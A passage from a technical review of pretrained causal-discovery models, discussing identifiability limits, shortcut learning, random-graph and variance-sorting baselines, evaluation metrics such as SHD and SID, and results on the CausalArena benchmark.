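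The joint density is the density of X multiplied by the density of N at y + x:

p(x, y) = exp(−x − e^(−x)) · exp(−(y + x) − e^(−(y + x))) = exp(−2x − y − e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y)))

Now suppose Y is the cause. Give it the *logistic* density e^(−y)/(1 + e^(−y))², which is symmetric and bell-shaped. Let X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M, where M is independent of Y and has the density exp(−2m − e^(−m)). To find the joint density, substitute m = x − log(1 + e^(−y)) and multiply by the density of Y:

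p(x, y) = exp(−2x)(1 + e^(−y))² · exp(−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y))) · e^(−y)/(1 + e^(−y))²

The squared terms cancel and leave the same joint density as before. A straight line with X as the cause and a curve with Y as the cause therefore produce the same distribution of data. LiNGAM would choose X as the cause because it does not consider curves.

CSIvA networks trained only on the linear version correctly identified X as the cause, and those trained only on the curved version correctly identified Y. Because the two versions have the same distribution, these networks would give opposite answers for the same table. A network trained on an equal mix got about half the directions wrong. With an 80:20 mix, Bayes' rule would give the more common version a probability of 0.8, however many rows the table had.

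The example also shows that a network may not need to learn how the two columns are related. In both versions, X has the skewed distribution and Y the symmetric one, so a network trained on the linear version could succeed by always choosing the skewed column as the cause. That rule is valid for these training data but not for linear models in general.

Such exact coincidences are rare. Montagna and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of models that includes all three of their mechanism types, the ambiguous cases fill only a tiny part of the space of possible distributions. But the proof assumes unlimited data, and with a few hundred rows many more pairs of models will be practically impossible to tell apart.

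### What "genuine" could mean

The best-known case against calling a pretrained model causal concerns language models. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out that a person can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and analysing the numbers, or by reading it on Wikipedia. Language models learn in the second way, and Zečević and colleagues argue that these models repeat causal knowledge without having inferred it. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the causal fact, but say that this would be very hard to prove.

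The experiments provide only partial support. Early models such as GPT-3 did poorly on simple causal chains, but GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "quab" and "blaong". It could not have read about these relationships in training, so it must have combined the statements in the prompt. This shows that GPT-4 could reason from causal statements, but the questions did not test whether it could infer causes from data.

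Models such as CSIvA don't take column names as input, but a version of the pattern-matching criticism still applies to them because they learn which graphs tend to go with which kinds of table. However, the graph of a new table is not in the training data, so the network has to infer it from the table's values.

One reply is that we can ask no more of any method than correct inference under stated assumptions. If matching statistical patterns to graphs is not causal inference, then the PC algorithm does not do causal inference either. Zečević and colleagues partly accept this reasoning, since they define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever that answer came from.

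The best possible pattern matcher for a simulator's tables would output the same P(G | D) as a perfect Bayesian reasoner with the same assumptions. High accuracy on new tables from the same simulator therefore can't show which of the two a network resembles.

Real networks fall short of this ideal, so the difference matters. An analyst can read PC's assumptions in a few lines and consider whether they are plausible, but a network's assumptions are spread across the simulator's code, and the network may have learned only some of them. LiNGAM also relies on the independence of the residuals, which theory connects to causal direction. A network may rely on a feature that matches the direction only in its simulator, such as a column's skewness in the Gumbel example.

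For practical purposes, a model's causal inference is therefore genuine if its answer changes when the evidence about the graph changes, stays the same when only irrelevant features change, and is as uncertain as the assumptions require. Researchers can test these three properties without settling whether the model has any understanding.

### Tests that can tell the difference

| Test | Result expected from correct inference | Result expected from a shortcut |
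|---|---|---|
| Tables that do not reveal the direction | Probability of 0.5 for each direction | Confident answers |
| New mechanisms or noise covered by the assumptions | Similar accuracy | Much lower accuracy |
| The same columns in a different order | The same arrows | Arrows that depend on position |
| A column in different units | The same arrows, unless the assumptions make scale informative | Arrows that flip |
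| The same correlations but different graphs | Different arrows if noise or curvature reveals them | The same arrows |
| Predictions grouped by confidence | 70 per cent of arrows given a probability of 0.7 are real | Confidence that does not match accuracy |
| Predictions for new interventions | Correct predictions, or appropriate uncertainty | Predictions that simply follow the correlation |

Researchers have run several of these tests, though rarely on the same model. CSIvA failed most clearly on the test with unseen noise.

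Accuracy is a poor measure when the causal direction can't be determined from the table. If a coin flip decides the direction of each linear Gaussian pair, every method will be right about half the time, even one that ignores the data. The 50 per cent error that Montagna and colleagues report shows that the test tables contained no accidental clue, but not that CSIvA's predictions reflected this uncertainty. Testing that requires the probability CSIvA assigned to each direction.

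Dhir and colleagues came closer with linear Gaussian pairs with rescaled columns. They trained AVICI, CSIvA and their own model, BCNP, on such pairs and drew 500 graphs from each model for each of 100 test tables.

| Graph | AVICI | CSIvA | BCNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First column causes second | 25.9% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Second column causes first | 23.4% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
| No arrow | 31.9% | 0% | 1.2% |
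| Arrows in both directions | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |

AVICI predicts each arrow separately, so it often drew arrows in both directions between two variables, or no arrow at all. BCNP avoids loops by sampling a causal order, then adding only arrows that agree with it.

The ideal-looking percentages for CSIvA and BCNP combine all 100 tables, so a model that gave one direction a probability near one for half the tables, and the other direction the same for the rest, would produce the same percentages. AVICI's figures are more informative. It drew the first arrow in 44.6 per cent of samples, the second in 42.2 per cent, and both together in 18.8 per cent, which is the product of the first two rates. If it had strongly favoured one direction for most tables, the two arrows would rarely have appeared together. It must therefore have given each direction a probability of a little under one half for nearly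 every table.

The same experiment gives some evidence that none of the models is strongly biased towards the first or second column, because such a bias would have produced an uneven split, and no model shows one. AVICI and BCNP treat columns symmetrically by design, but CSIvA does not. A more direct test of CSIvA would be to reorder the columns of a single table, preferably one with more than two variables, and compare the predicted arrows.

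Changing the units should make no difference to CDFM or to the version of CSIvA that Montagna and colleagues trained, because both receive columns that are already rescaled. It is a more useful test for models such as SEA, whose input depends on the units.

### Holding the correlation fixed

*CDFM* describes an experiment that amounts to a test with matched correlations. Each pair follows the equation Y = X + bX³ + N, where X and N start out Gaussian. The size of each value of X and N is then raised to a power q, with its sign kept, to make both distributions less Gaussian. When b is 0, X and N have the same variance for every q, so the correlation between X and Y stays at about 0.71. A model that used only correlations would therefore do no better than chance.

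CDFM was right about half the time in the Gaussian case (q = 1), but its accuracy rose to 100 per cent as q moved away from 1 in either direction. With Gaussian noise and a curvature b of at least 0.1 in magnitude, it was at least 97 per cent accurate. So it used information beyond the correlation.

These results come from copies of CDFM fine-tuned on the same family of equations. They show that the network can learn to recognise where the direction is identifiable, but not that the general-purpose version can already do so. A shortcut could also explain the results for q. When X and N are equally non-Gaussian, their sum Y is closer to Gaussian than either, so a network could succeed by always choosing the less Gaussian column as the cause.

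A better test would use a Gaussian cause and strongly non-Gaussian noise. Suppose X is Gaussian with variance 1 and N is uniform with variance 4. Y is then less Gaussian than X, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In theory, LiNGAM can still identify X as the cause because the noise is not Gaussian.

The researchers also tested whether CDFM can use colliders. They generated 100 rows of data for every distinct shape of causal graph with five variables. The data were linear Gaussian, so only conditional independences could reveal direction. Another fine-tuned copy of CDFM came close to the best possible score for a method that knew every independence exactly and guessed the remaining directions. Its score rose with the number of colliders, as theory predicts. PC showed the same trend, but errors in its independence tests lowered its score.

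### Confidence and new interventions

Dhir and colleagues reported a score that penalises false confidence, though they did not group BCNP's predictions by confidence. The score is the total log probability that a model gives to the actual presence or absence of every possible arrow. In one test, the graphs had 20 variables and an average of 60 arrows out of a possible 380. A model that gave every arrow a probability of 60/380, regardless of the table, would score about −166.

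On linear data, BCNP scored −122 and AVICI −126, so both extracted useful information. CSIvA scored −169, which suggests it had learned little beyond how common arrows are. Because of memory limits, its network was smaller than the other two in this experiment. BayesDAG, which fits a Bayesian model to each table separately, scored −1,509, so it must have been confidently wrong about many arrows. Its probabilities were much worse than those of the pretrained networks, even though it is explicitly Bayesian in design.

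The most direct test is to have the model predict the effect of a new intervention, which is what a causal graph is supposed to tell us. In *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called MACE-TNP to make such predictions from observational data without producing a graph.

In a linear Gaussian pair with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, setting X to 2 gives Y an average of 1.6 if X causes Y, and 0 if Y causes X. Under symmetric assumptions, the correct forecast is an equal mixture of two distributions, one centred on 1.6 and the other on 0. A model that only followed the correlation would put all the weight on the distribution centred on 1.6.

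One can calculate the exact Bayesian forecast for pairs of this general kind. MACE-TNP's forecasts approached it as the number of rows grew, whether or not the direction was identifiable. This is stronger evidence than 50 per cent accuracy, because it compares the model's uncertainty with the correct amount for each table. When the direction was not identifiable, the forecasts remained some distance from the true effect, as they should. Adding five rows from a real intervention brought them closer.

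With three variables, a model also has to account for the third variable's causal role. Suppose Y = X + Z + noise, where X and Z each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If Z causes X, then raising X by 1 leaves Z unchanged and raises Y by 1. If X causes Z, then Z rises by 0.8 and Y rises by 1.8. MACE-TNP's forecasts became more accurate with more rows in both kinds of system, so it had learned to treat Z differently in each. But Dhir and colleagues made the graphs identifiable through assumptions about the noise variances. If a real table violates those assumptions, the model could give a wrong answer with high confidence.

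MACE-TNP also did worse on mechanisms that were not in its training data. Dhir and colleagues trained one version on smooth random functions (Gaussian processes) and another on small neural networks. The scores below measure how improbable the true outcomes were under each model's forecast, so lower is better. DECI is a causal model that researchers fit separately to each dataset.

| Model | Gaussian process data | Neural network data |
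|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gaussian processes | 564 | 608 |
| Trained on neural networks | 678 | 528 |
| Trained on both | 584 | 531 |
| DECI | 632 | 588 |

Each specialised version beat DECI on the type of mechanism it was trained on but did worse than DECI on unfamiliar mechanisms. Training on both types recovered most of the lost accuracy, much as mixed training did for CSIvA.

Dhir and colleagues also tested a version of MACE-TNP, trained only on simulations, on real interventions in the Sachs protein data. It scored 999 and DECI scored 1,001, each with an uncertainty of more than 100. The test covered five interventions on one biological system, too few to show whether MACE-TNP's success on simulated interventions carries over to real ones.

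## Which baselines and metrics make a score meaningful?

MACE-TNP and DECI had almost the same score on the protein data, but we can't tell whether either has learned anything without also knowing the score of a method that ignores the data. When the output is a graph, we can calculate many such baseline scores exactly.

### What guessing scores

A table with d variables has M = d(d − 1)/2 pairs of variables. Suppose the true graph links t of these pairs, and somebody links g pairs at random. Each guessed link has a probability of t/M of being real, so the expected number of correct links is g·t/M. Dividing by g gives the precision, and dividing by t gives the recall:

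expected precision = t/M  expected recall = g/M

Ten variables form 45 pairs. If the true graph has 20 links, a random skeleton has an expected precision of 20/45, or 0.44. A randomly directed arrow on a real link points the right way half the time, so the expected precision on arrows is 0.22. If the guess also has 20 arrows, its expected recall and F1 are the same as its expected precision.

Guessing more links does not change the expected precision, but each extra link raises the expected recall. Linking all 45 pairs gives a skeleton F1 of 0.62 without looking at the data. Directing those links according to a random causal order gives an average directed F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for 20 random arrows.

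*Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) derives these formulas and shows that random guesses can score well when the true graph is dense. In one example, the true graph had five variables and 8 of the 10 possible links. Random graphs with seven links had a median skeleton precision of 0.86 and median recall of 0.75.

The number of correct guesses follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, which also describes the number of red balls drawn from an urn without replacement. This gives an exact test of whether a skeleton is better than chance. Petersen applied it to a study of depression and heart disease in 3,145 Danish men. A graph from a version of PC and a graph from two experts each had 30 links among 22 variables, and they shared 10 links. Random guessing would match about four links on average, and would match ten or more with probability 0.002. If we treat the experts'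 graph as correct, the algorithm's precision was only 0.33, but this is much better evidence of learning than the 0.86 in the five-variable example.

### Negative controls

Petersen calls the random graph a *negative control*, by analogy with a plot of seeds that receives no fertiliser. Most papers on causal discovery compare a new algorithm only with older ones. This is like comparing two fertilisers without an untreated plot, which can't show whether either works.

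The full distribution of scores that depend on direction probably has no simple formula, because each arrow restricts the others when loops are banned. Petersen therefore simulates it. For each graph that an algorithm predicts, he draws a random graph with a similar number of links and scores both against the true graph. If the algorithm returns a CPDAG, he converts the random graph to one too.

Petersen tried this with PC on linear Gaussian tables with 10 variables and 400 rows. The last column shows how often the random graph did at least as well as PC.

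| True graph | Measure | PC | Random graph | Random at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 links | Skeleton precision | 0.85 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 30 links | SHD | 27.3 | 31.2 | 20% |
| 15 links | Skeleton precision | 0.90 | 0.33 | Under 0.1% |
| 15 links | SHD | 10.1 | 21.3 | 0.2% |
| 15 links | Precision of directions | 0.90 | 0.52 | 27% |

PC's skeleton precision was nearly the same for both kinds of graph, but far more impressive for the sparse ones. The direction scores varied so much between runs that they overlapped considerably even when their averages were far apart.

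Petersen treats the last column as a p-value and concludes that no measure distinguished PC from guessing on the dense graphs. But the column compares individual graphs, not averages. PC can be clearly better on average even if random graphs match it in 12 per cent of comparisons, and enough simulations would show this.

Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, tested a new method, GLM-DAGMA, with the same kind of control. They simulated binary and count data with ten variables, 1,000 times per setting. On binary data from sparse random graphs, GLM-DAGMA had an average SHD of 2.3, compared with 16.9 for random guesses with the same number of links. On count data, the random guesses did at least as well as GLM-DAGMA in less than 1 per cent of runs. This rules out luck, but the simulated data came from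 the same family of models that GLM-DAGMA fits, so the test does not show how well the method works when its assumptions fail.

### Sorting by variance

A method can also beat random graphs by using an accidental clue in the simulated data, the best known being variance. For example, in the chain X→Z→Y, if Z = X + noise, Y = Z + noise, and X and both noise terms have variance 1, then X, Z and Y have variances 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the columns by variance therefore gives the causal order.

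*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) introduced *varsortability* to measure this pattern. It is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. The chain has three directed paths, X→Z, Z→Y and X→Z→Y, and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. Recording X in units half as large doubles its values and raises its variance to 4. Only Z→Y then leads to a higher variance, so varsortability falls to 1/3, although the causal mechanism is the same.

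Common simulators produce high varsortability because each variable receives variance from its causes and adds its own noise. In the main simulations of Reisach and colleagues, the coefficients had absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so two-thirds of these values were above 1. A value above 1 is enough to make the effect more variable than its cause if no other path connects the two. Varsortability in these simulations averaged more than 0.94.

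Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple method, *sortnregress*, to test how informative this clue is. It sorts the columns by variance, then predicts each column from the earlier ones with LASSO regression. In the chain, it predicts Y from X and Z. X adds nothing once Z is known, so with enough rows the method outputs only X→Z and Z→Y.

On the raw simulated data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related method that uses a Gaussian likelihood. When the researchers *standardised* the data, giving every column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did much worse, while the version that allows unequal variances improved. The drop fits the earlier two-variable example, in which squared error favoured the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. In the Sachs protein data, varsortability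 was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and no method was consistently ahead.

Running sortnregress with a random order instead of sorting by variance shows what regression can achieve without any information about direction. The difference between the two results shows how much the variances reveal. Reisach and colleagues compared the two orders on nonlinear data, drawing an arrow from each variable to every later one in the order. On sparse random graphs, sorting by variance led to an average of 7.7 wrong predictions about interventions, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

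Li and colleagues cite varsortability as their reason for including RandomRegress, the random-order control, in their tests of TabCausal. But RandomRegress does not use variance, so TabCausal's large lead over it does not show that TabCausal doesn't use variance. To test that, they would have needed to run the same regressions with the columns sorted by variance.

### What standardising leaves behind

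Standardising gives every column the same variance but does not change the correlations. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Z and 0.82 between Z and Y. The second link is stronger because noise accounts for half of Z's variance but only a third of Y's. In a longer chain of this kind, noise would account for only 10% of the tenth variable's variance.

Reisach and colleagues showed that a simple rule can use this pattern by taking causation to run in the direction in which the correlations grow stronger. The rule does better than chance even on linear Gaussian data, where the chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent, because the simulator draws every coefficient and noise variance in the same way.

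In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to graphs of any shape. They calculate each variable's R², the share of its variance that the other variables can predict. They define *R²-sortability* like varsortability, but with R² in place of variance. Changing a variable's units does not affect R²-sortability.

| | X | Z | Y | Sortability |
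|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Variance after standardising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R² before or after standardising | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| R² if each variable is rescaled before it affects the next | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Z has the highest R² because it has a neighbour on each side to predict it, so sorting by R² does not recover the exact order here. It still puts X first, which a random order usually would not do.

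A better remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to rescale Z before using it to generate Y. Noise then makes up the same share of both variables, and the R² pattern disappears from this chain. Deng and colleagues simulate their linear Gaussian data this way, and Arrow's simulator does the same. Many benchmarks rescale only the finished table, which leaves the pattern in place.

The 2023 study also tested a version of sortnregress that sorts variables by R², using 1,000 standardised rows of linear Gaussian data from graphs with 20 variables and 40 arrows. When R²-sortability was close to 1, the method beat PC and matched or beat a fast version of GES. On graphs with a few highly connected hubs, it beat both except at the lowest levels of R²-sortability.

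R² was less useful on the Sachs data, even though R²-sortability was 0.82. Sorting by R² gave an average SHD of 14.4, compared with 11.4 for PC, 16.2 for a random order and 17 for an empty graph. One dataset can't show how common high R²-sortability is in practice, and Reisach and colleagues leave that question open. A model that uses R²-sortability is relying on a reasonable assumption if real systems often have high values, but otherwise it has learned an artifact of its simulated training data.

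### Baselines and the explanations they test

A pretrained model can score well for several reasons other than causal inference. Each baseline below tests one of them.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random graphs with the same number of arrows | The score is no better than guessing |
| Regression after sorting by variance, and again by R² | The simulator reveals the causal order by accident |
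| A classical method whose assumptions fit the data | The data are easy for any suitable method |
| A tuned classical method with a fair time limit | The older methods had poor settings or stopped too early |
| A simple classifier with the same statistics as input | The statistics do the work, not the network |
| The same table with each column shuffled separately | The answer comes from names, column positions or single columns |

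The choice of classical method can reverse the conclusion. On linear data with non-Gaussian noise, TabCausal beat GES by a large margin but did slightly worse than LiNGAM, which assumes exactly this kind of data. TabCausal may still be more useful to someone who does not know what kind of data they have, but testing that claim requires several kinds of data.

Tuning matters because settings such as PC's significance level largely determine how many links an algorithm draws. In Petersen's experiment with 30 true links, PC drew only 13.3 on average, and it would have drawn more with a looser threshold. Petersen recommends adjusting the algorithms so that they draw the same number of links, or comparing each one with its own negative control. Tuning PC on some of the pretrained model's training tables would also be fair, since the model has already learned from thousands or millions of them.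 The time limit should reflect the intended use, since a scientist with one important dataset could let an algorithm run overnight.

Pretrained models can also learn the typical number of arrows from their simulator. If every training and test graph has two arrows per variable, as CALM's did, the model can use that number without inferring it from the data. Petersen identifies this flaw in the tests of several earlier models trained on simulated graphs, and recommends testing a range of densities and reporting the results for each separately.

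The simple classifier is the control missing from the tests of CALM and FoundCause.

If researchers shuffle each column separately, a model should find almost no links. If its ranking of possible arrows still agrees with the original graph, with an average AUROC clearly above 0.5, the model is getting information from column names, column positions or features of single columns, such as skewness. This control cannot replace a baseline that sorts by variance. Sortnregress takes its arrow directions from the variances in the original table, but it draws almost no arrows in a shuffled table because its regressions find nothing.

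All of these comparisons need repeated runs. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) re-examined RealCause, a tool that fits a model to real data and then generates test data for methods that estimate treatment effects. They first reproduced the published error of 0.17 for a true effect of 4.02. Over 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. They report that the top-ranked method with one seed can be among the worst with another. They do not conclude that researchers should abandon simulations, since only simulations let them control every assumption and know the right answer.

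### Why SHD favours sparse graphs

Missing, false and reversed links each add one error to the structural Hamming distance (SHD). Suppose a method gives a link a probability of q and treats both directions as equally likely. Leaving the link out adds q errors on average. Drawing it adds 1 − q for the chance that the link is false, plus q/2 for the chance that it is real but reversed. Drawing the link therefore gives a lower expected SHD only if q is above two-thirds.

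This makes an empty graph hard to beat. With 10 variables and 20 true arrows, the empty graph has an SHD of 20, while a random graph with 20 arrows averages 26.7. A method that draws 10 correct arrows and 10 between unlinked variables also has an SHD of 20, even though its directed F1 of 0.5 is more than twice chance level.

Petersen's results for the Sachs data show how this affects a ranking. These use the version of the accepted graph with 20 arrows.

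| Method | Links drawn | SHD | Average SHD of random graphs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.5 | 0.001 |
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.1 | 0.050 |
| LiNGAM | 33 | 30 | 34.4 | 0.083 |
| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.2 | 0.114 |
| BOSS | 32 | 35 | 35.2 | 0.510 |

NOTEARS has the lowest SHD of the five, but PC is further from chance. NOTEARS benefits from drawing fewer links, and the empty graph, with an SHD of 20, has a lower SHD than all five. The p-values correct for the number of links, but they only measure the evidence against guessing, so a graph can be clearly better than chance and still contain too many errors to be useful.

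### How to score an undirected link

Scoring PC or GES requires a rule for the links they leave undirected. Suppose the truth is the chain X→Z→Y and PC returns X–Z–Y. This is the best answer that independence tests alone can give, but its score depends entirely on that rule.

| Rule for undirected links | Directed F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| Count each one as an error | 0 | 2 |
| Count each one as two opposite arrows | 0.67 | 2 |
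| Draw a random graph from the equivalence class | 0.5 on average | 1 on average |
| Point each one from the earlier column to the later | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Choose the true direction | 1 | 0 |
| Convert the true graph to a CPDAG as well | Not applicable | 0 |

Li and colleagues pointed links from earlier columns to later ones, which can also create a graph that PC has ruled out. For example, if the columns are in the order X, Y, Z, this rule turns the links X–Z–Y into the collider X→Z←Y.

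In the 2023 study of R²-sortability, PC and GES were given the true direction wherever possible. This deliberately favours them, so a simple baseline that still beats them is more convincing. The same rule would be a poor way to show that PC can determine direction.

Deng and colleagues convert both graphs to CPDAGs before computing SHD, as does *NOTREKS* (2026), a study of another structure-learning method. This is the fairest rule for linear Gaussian data, because no method loses points for a direction the data cannot determine. But it gives no credit to LiNGAM or a pretrained model for correctly using non-Gaussian noise to direct a link that independence tests leave undirected. Conversion can also magnify an error. If a method predicts X→Z←Y for the chain, one arrow is reversed and the SHD is 1. After conversion, the true graph has two undirected links and the prediction has two arrows,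 so the SHD is 2.

PC's output can also depend on how the software handles contradictions. Faltenbacher and colleagues explain that test errors can lead PC to direct the same link both ways at different stages. Some versions mark the conflict, some overwrite the earlier direction with the later one, and others keep the direction supported by the more convincing p-value. Overwriting makes the result depend on column order and leaves no sign of the conflict in the final graph. Papers therefore need to state which rule they used.

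### Rankings and thresholds

AUROC is designed for methods that rank possible arrows, so it puts a method that returns a single graph at a disadvantage. Suppose that 20 of the 90 possible arrows between 10 variables are true and 70 are false. An algorithm draws 12 of the true arrows and 7 of the false ones. All the arrows it draws are tied, as are all those it leaves out. If ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.75.

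Suppose a pretrained model assigns probabilities and gives the same graph after applying a threshold. Its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96, depending on how it ranks the arrows within each group, above and below the threshold. A higher AUROC would reflect useful information about uncertainty, but not a better graph. Running the classical algorithm on many random subsamples of the rows and ranking each arrow by how often it appears would make the comparison fairer. So would comparing only the final graphs.

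AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare true arrows are, so a method can have a high AUROC even if its precision is as low as CALM's could have been.

The threshold that turns probabilities into a graph can inflate F1 if researchers choose it on the test data. For example, if a model gives all 90 possible arrows the same probability, a threshold just below that value draws every arrow, for a precision of 0.22, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.36. That is higher than the F1 of 0.22 that 20 random arrows would get, even though the model's probabilities contain no information about the table. Researchers should choose both the threshold and PC's significance level on separate tables, then keep both fixed.

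### Counting wrong predictions about interventions

F1 and SHD weight all arrows equally, but some mistakes matter much more than others to someone who wants to predict the effect of an intervention. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposed counting the ordered pairs of variables for which an analyst who relied on the predicted graph would incorrectly calculate the effect on the second variable of setting the first.

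In *parent adjustment*, the analyst estimates the effect of X on Y by comparing rows with different values of X but the same values of X's direct causes, then averaging the results. If the graph shows Y as a direct cause of X, the analyst concludes that X has no effect on Y. *Structural intervention distance* (SID) is the number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which parent adjustment gives the wrong answer, assuming unlimited data. For d variables, the maximum is d(d − 1), and lower is better.

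Suppose the true graph is again X→Z→Y, with correlations of 0.8 along each link. Two predictions that each have an SHD of 1 can have very different SIDs:

| Predicted graph | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| X→Z→Y with an extra arrow X→Y | 1 | 0 |
| X→Z←Y | 1 | 3 |
| No arrows | 2 | 3 |

The extra arrow does no harm, because the analyst would estimate the direct effect of X on Y as zero. The reversed arrow would lead the analyst to three wrong conclusions: that Z has no effect on Y, that Y affects Z, and that Y affects X. For example, they would expect setting Y to 1 to raise X to 0.64, when it would leave X unchanged.

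SID therefore depends mainly on the causal order. A graph that links every pair in the correct order has an SID of 0, even if most of its arrows are false. This is nearly the opposite of SHD's preference for sparse graphs, so the two measures are more informative together. Li and colleagues' named scenarios with interventions provide an example:

| Method | Directed F1 | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
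| GIES | 0.88 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| NoDAGS | 0.86 | 3.2 | 14.0 |

NoDAGS, a method related to NOTEARS, made slightly fewer structural errors than GIES but more than three times as many wrong predictions about interventions. GIES would probably be the better choice for planning experiments.

SID counts a tiny error in an effect the same as a large one, and it ignores how much data an analyst would need to estimate the unnecessary arrows. It also depends on which graph is the true one. If the fully linked graph in the table were the truth and the chain were the prediction, the SID would be 1 instead of 0. It is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, and *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that averaging the scores from both directions does not solve the problem.

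For a CPDAG, SID gives only a range, because the undirected links could point either way. In Petersen's experiment with 15 true links, PC's average SID was between 29 and 52, too wide a range for a precise comparison. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) introduces a family of measures that compare CPDAGs directly and quickly, and *NOTREKS* uses one of them. For each pair of variables, the predicted CPDAG either specifies which variables to hold fixed or implies that holding variables fixed cannot determine the effect. The prediction counts as correct if its choice of variables is valid in the true CPDAG, or if both CPDAGs imply that the effect cannot be determined this way. This measure therefore counts it as a mistake to choose a direction for a linear Gaussian pair, which should be left undirected.

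## Do the results hold on test data unlike the training data?

Good baselines and metrics can show that a model beats guessing on a benchmark, but not how well it would do on a table from a different source. Unlike PC or GES, a pretrained model has learned from simulated tables, so its score also depends on how closely those tables resemble the test data. *CausalArena* calls this resemblance pretraining-evaluation overlap. In the extreme case, the test system was in the training data. More often, training and test data come from the same simulator, or from simulators with similar graphs, equations and noise.

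A fixed public benchmark also becomes weaker evidence over time, because developers can add its graphs and code to their training data. A later model's high score may then show only that it was trained on the test.

Developers can make training data resemble test data without training on the test data itself. FoundCause's training excluded its 14 benchmark tables and their graphs, but Blöbaum and colleagues gave about 6 per cent of the training tables positive, skewed values to resemble the Sachs protein data. About another 8 per cent pooled rows from several experimental conditions, as the full Sachs table does. These choices are sensible for a model that will analyse protein data, but they make its Sachs score a poorer guide to its performance on other kinds of table.

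### 1,200 new test systems

The CausalArena benchmark, published in September 2026, comes from the four researchers who built TabCausal. It contains 1,200 simulated systems in three families.

The 1,000 synthetic systems each have 10 to 100 variables, and together they include 10 kinds of graph, 16 kinds of equation and 15 kinds of noise. A single system can mix up to 10 kinds of equation, and three in four systems have an added difficulty, such as outliers, missing values or weak effects.

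The 100 operational systems imitate processes in areas such as health care, manufacturing and transport. In one, wildfire smoke raises the reading on an official air monitor. A high reading can trigger an alert, which changes how long people stay outdoors and how much smoke they inhale.

The 100 formula-based systems use scientific equations. One converts the air pressure p at a weather station to its sea-level equivalent, p × exp(gz/RT), where g is gravitational acceleration, z the station's height, R the gas constant for dry air and T the air temperature. The formula adds no noise, so any noise in the data comes from the instruments and other inputs.

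Language-model agents helped write the operational and formula-based systems from scenarios outlined by people, and both people and language models reviewed the systems. The meaningful labels make a system easier to inspect, but the numbers are still simulated, and the methods under test receive only the numbers.

*CausalArena* releases half of the systems in each family and holds back the rest for later tests, although its published results use all 1,200. This prevents developers from training on the held-back systems. It gives less protection against training on similar systems, because the paper describes the synthetic simulator in enough detail for someone to build a similar simulator.

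The researchers ran 18 methods on five 1,000-row tables from each system, without tuning the methods on the benchmark. They chose a direction at random for any link that PC or GIES left undirected. The table shows directed-edge F1 on observational data for some of the methods.

| Method | Synthetic | Operational | Formula-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
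| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SEA | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Arrow | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

FoundCause led in all three families. With 100 or more systems in each, the random error in an average is only about 0.01, so chance doesn't explain its lead. However, the researchers gave it a small advantage by scoring two versions of its output and reporting the one that did better on the simulated tests.

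TabCausal, their own model, which they might also have been expected to favour, scored well below FoundCause in two families and below GIES on the operational systems. Arrow scored below GIES in every family, and its own paper does not compare the two.

Low scores on the formula-based systems may be due to missing noise rather than to differences from a model's training data. About 73 per cent of the variables in these systems have no noise of their own, which can make independence tests miss real relations. Suppose Z is an exact function of X, and Z causes Y. Once X is fixed, Z cannot vary, so a test will find no relation between Z and Y, and PC may delete the true link between them.

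### More rows, columns and interventions

The researchers tested the effect of sample size on 100 synthetic systems with 30 variables. FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. TabCausal's rose from 0.33 to 0.57 over the same range. Arrow's peaked at about 0.36 with 1,000 to 2,000 rows, then fell to 0.33 with 10,000. Extra rows do not remove information, so an ideal method would not get worse on average. Arrow was trained on tables of at most 2,000 rows, which may explain the decline. If so, it should do better when given a random sample of 2,000 rows, as Blöbaum and colleagues gave it in their own tests.

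The number of variables made a larger difference:

| Method | Variables in training | F1, 10 variables | F1, 30 variables | F1, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 2–50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
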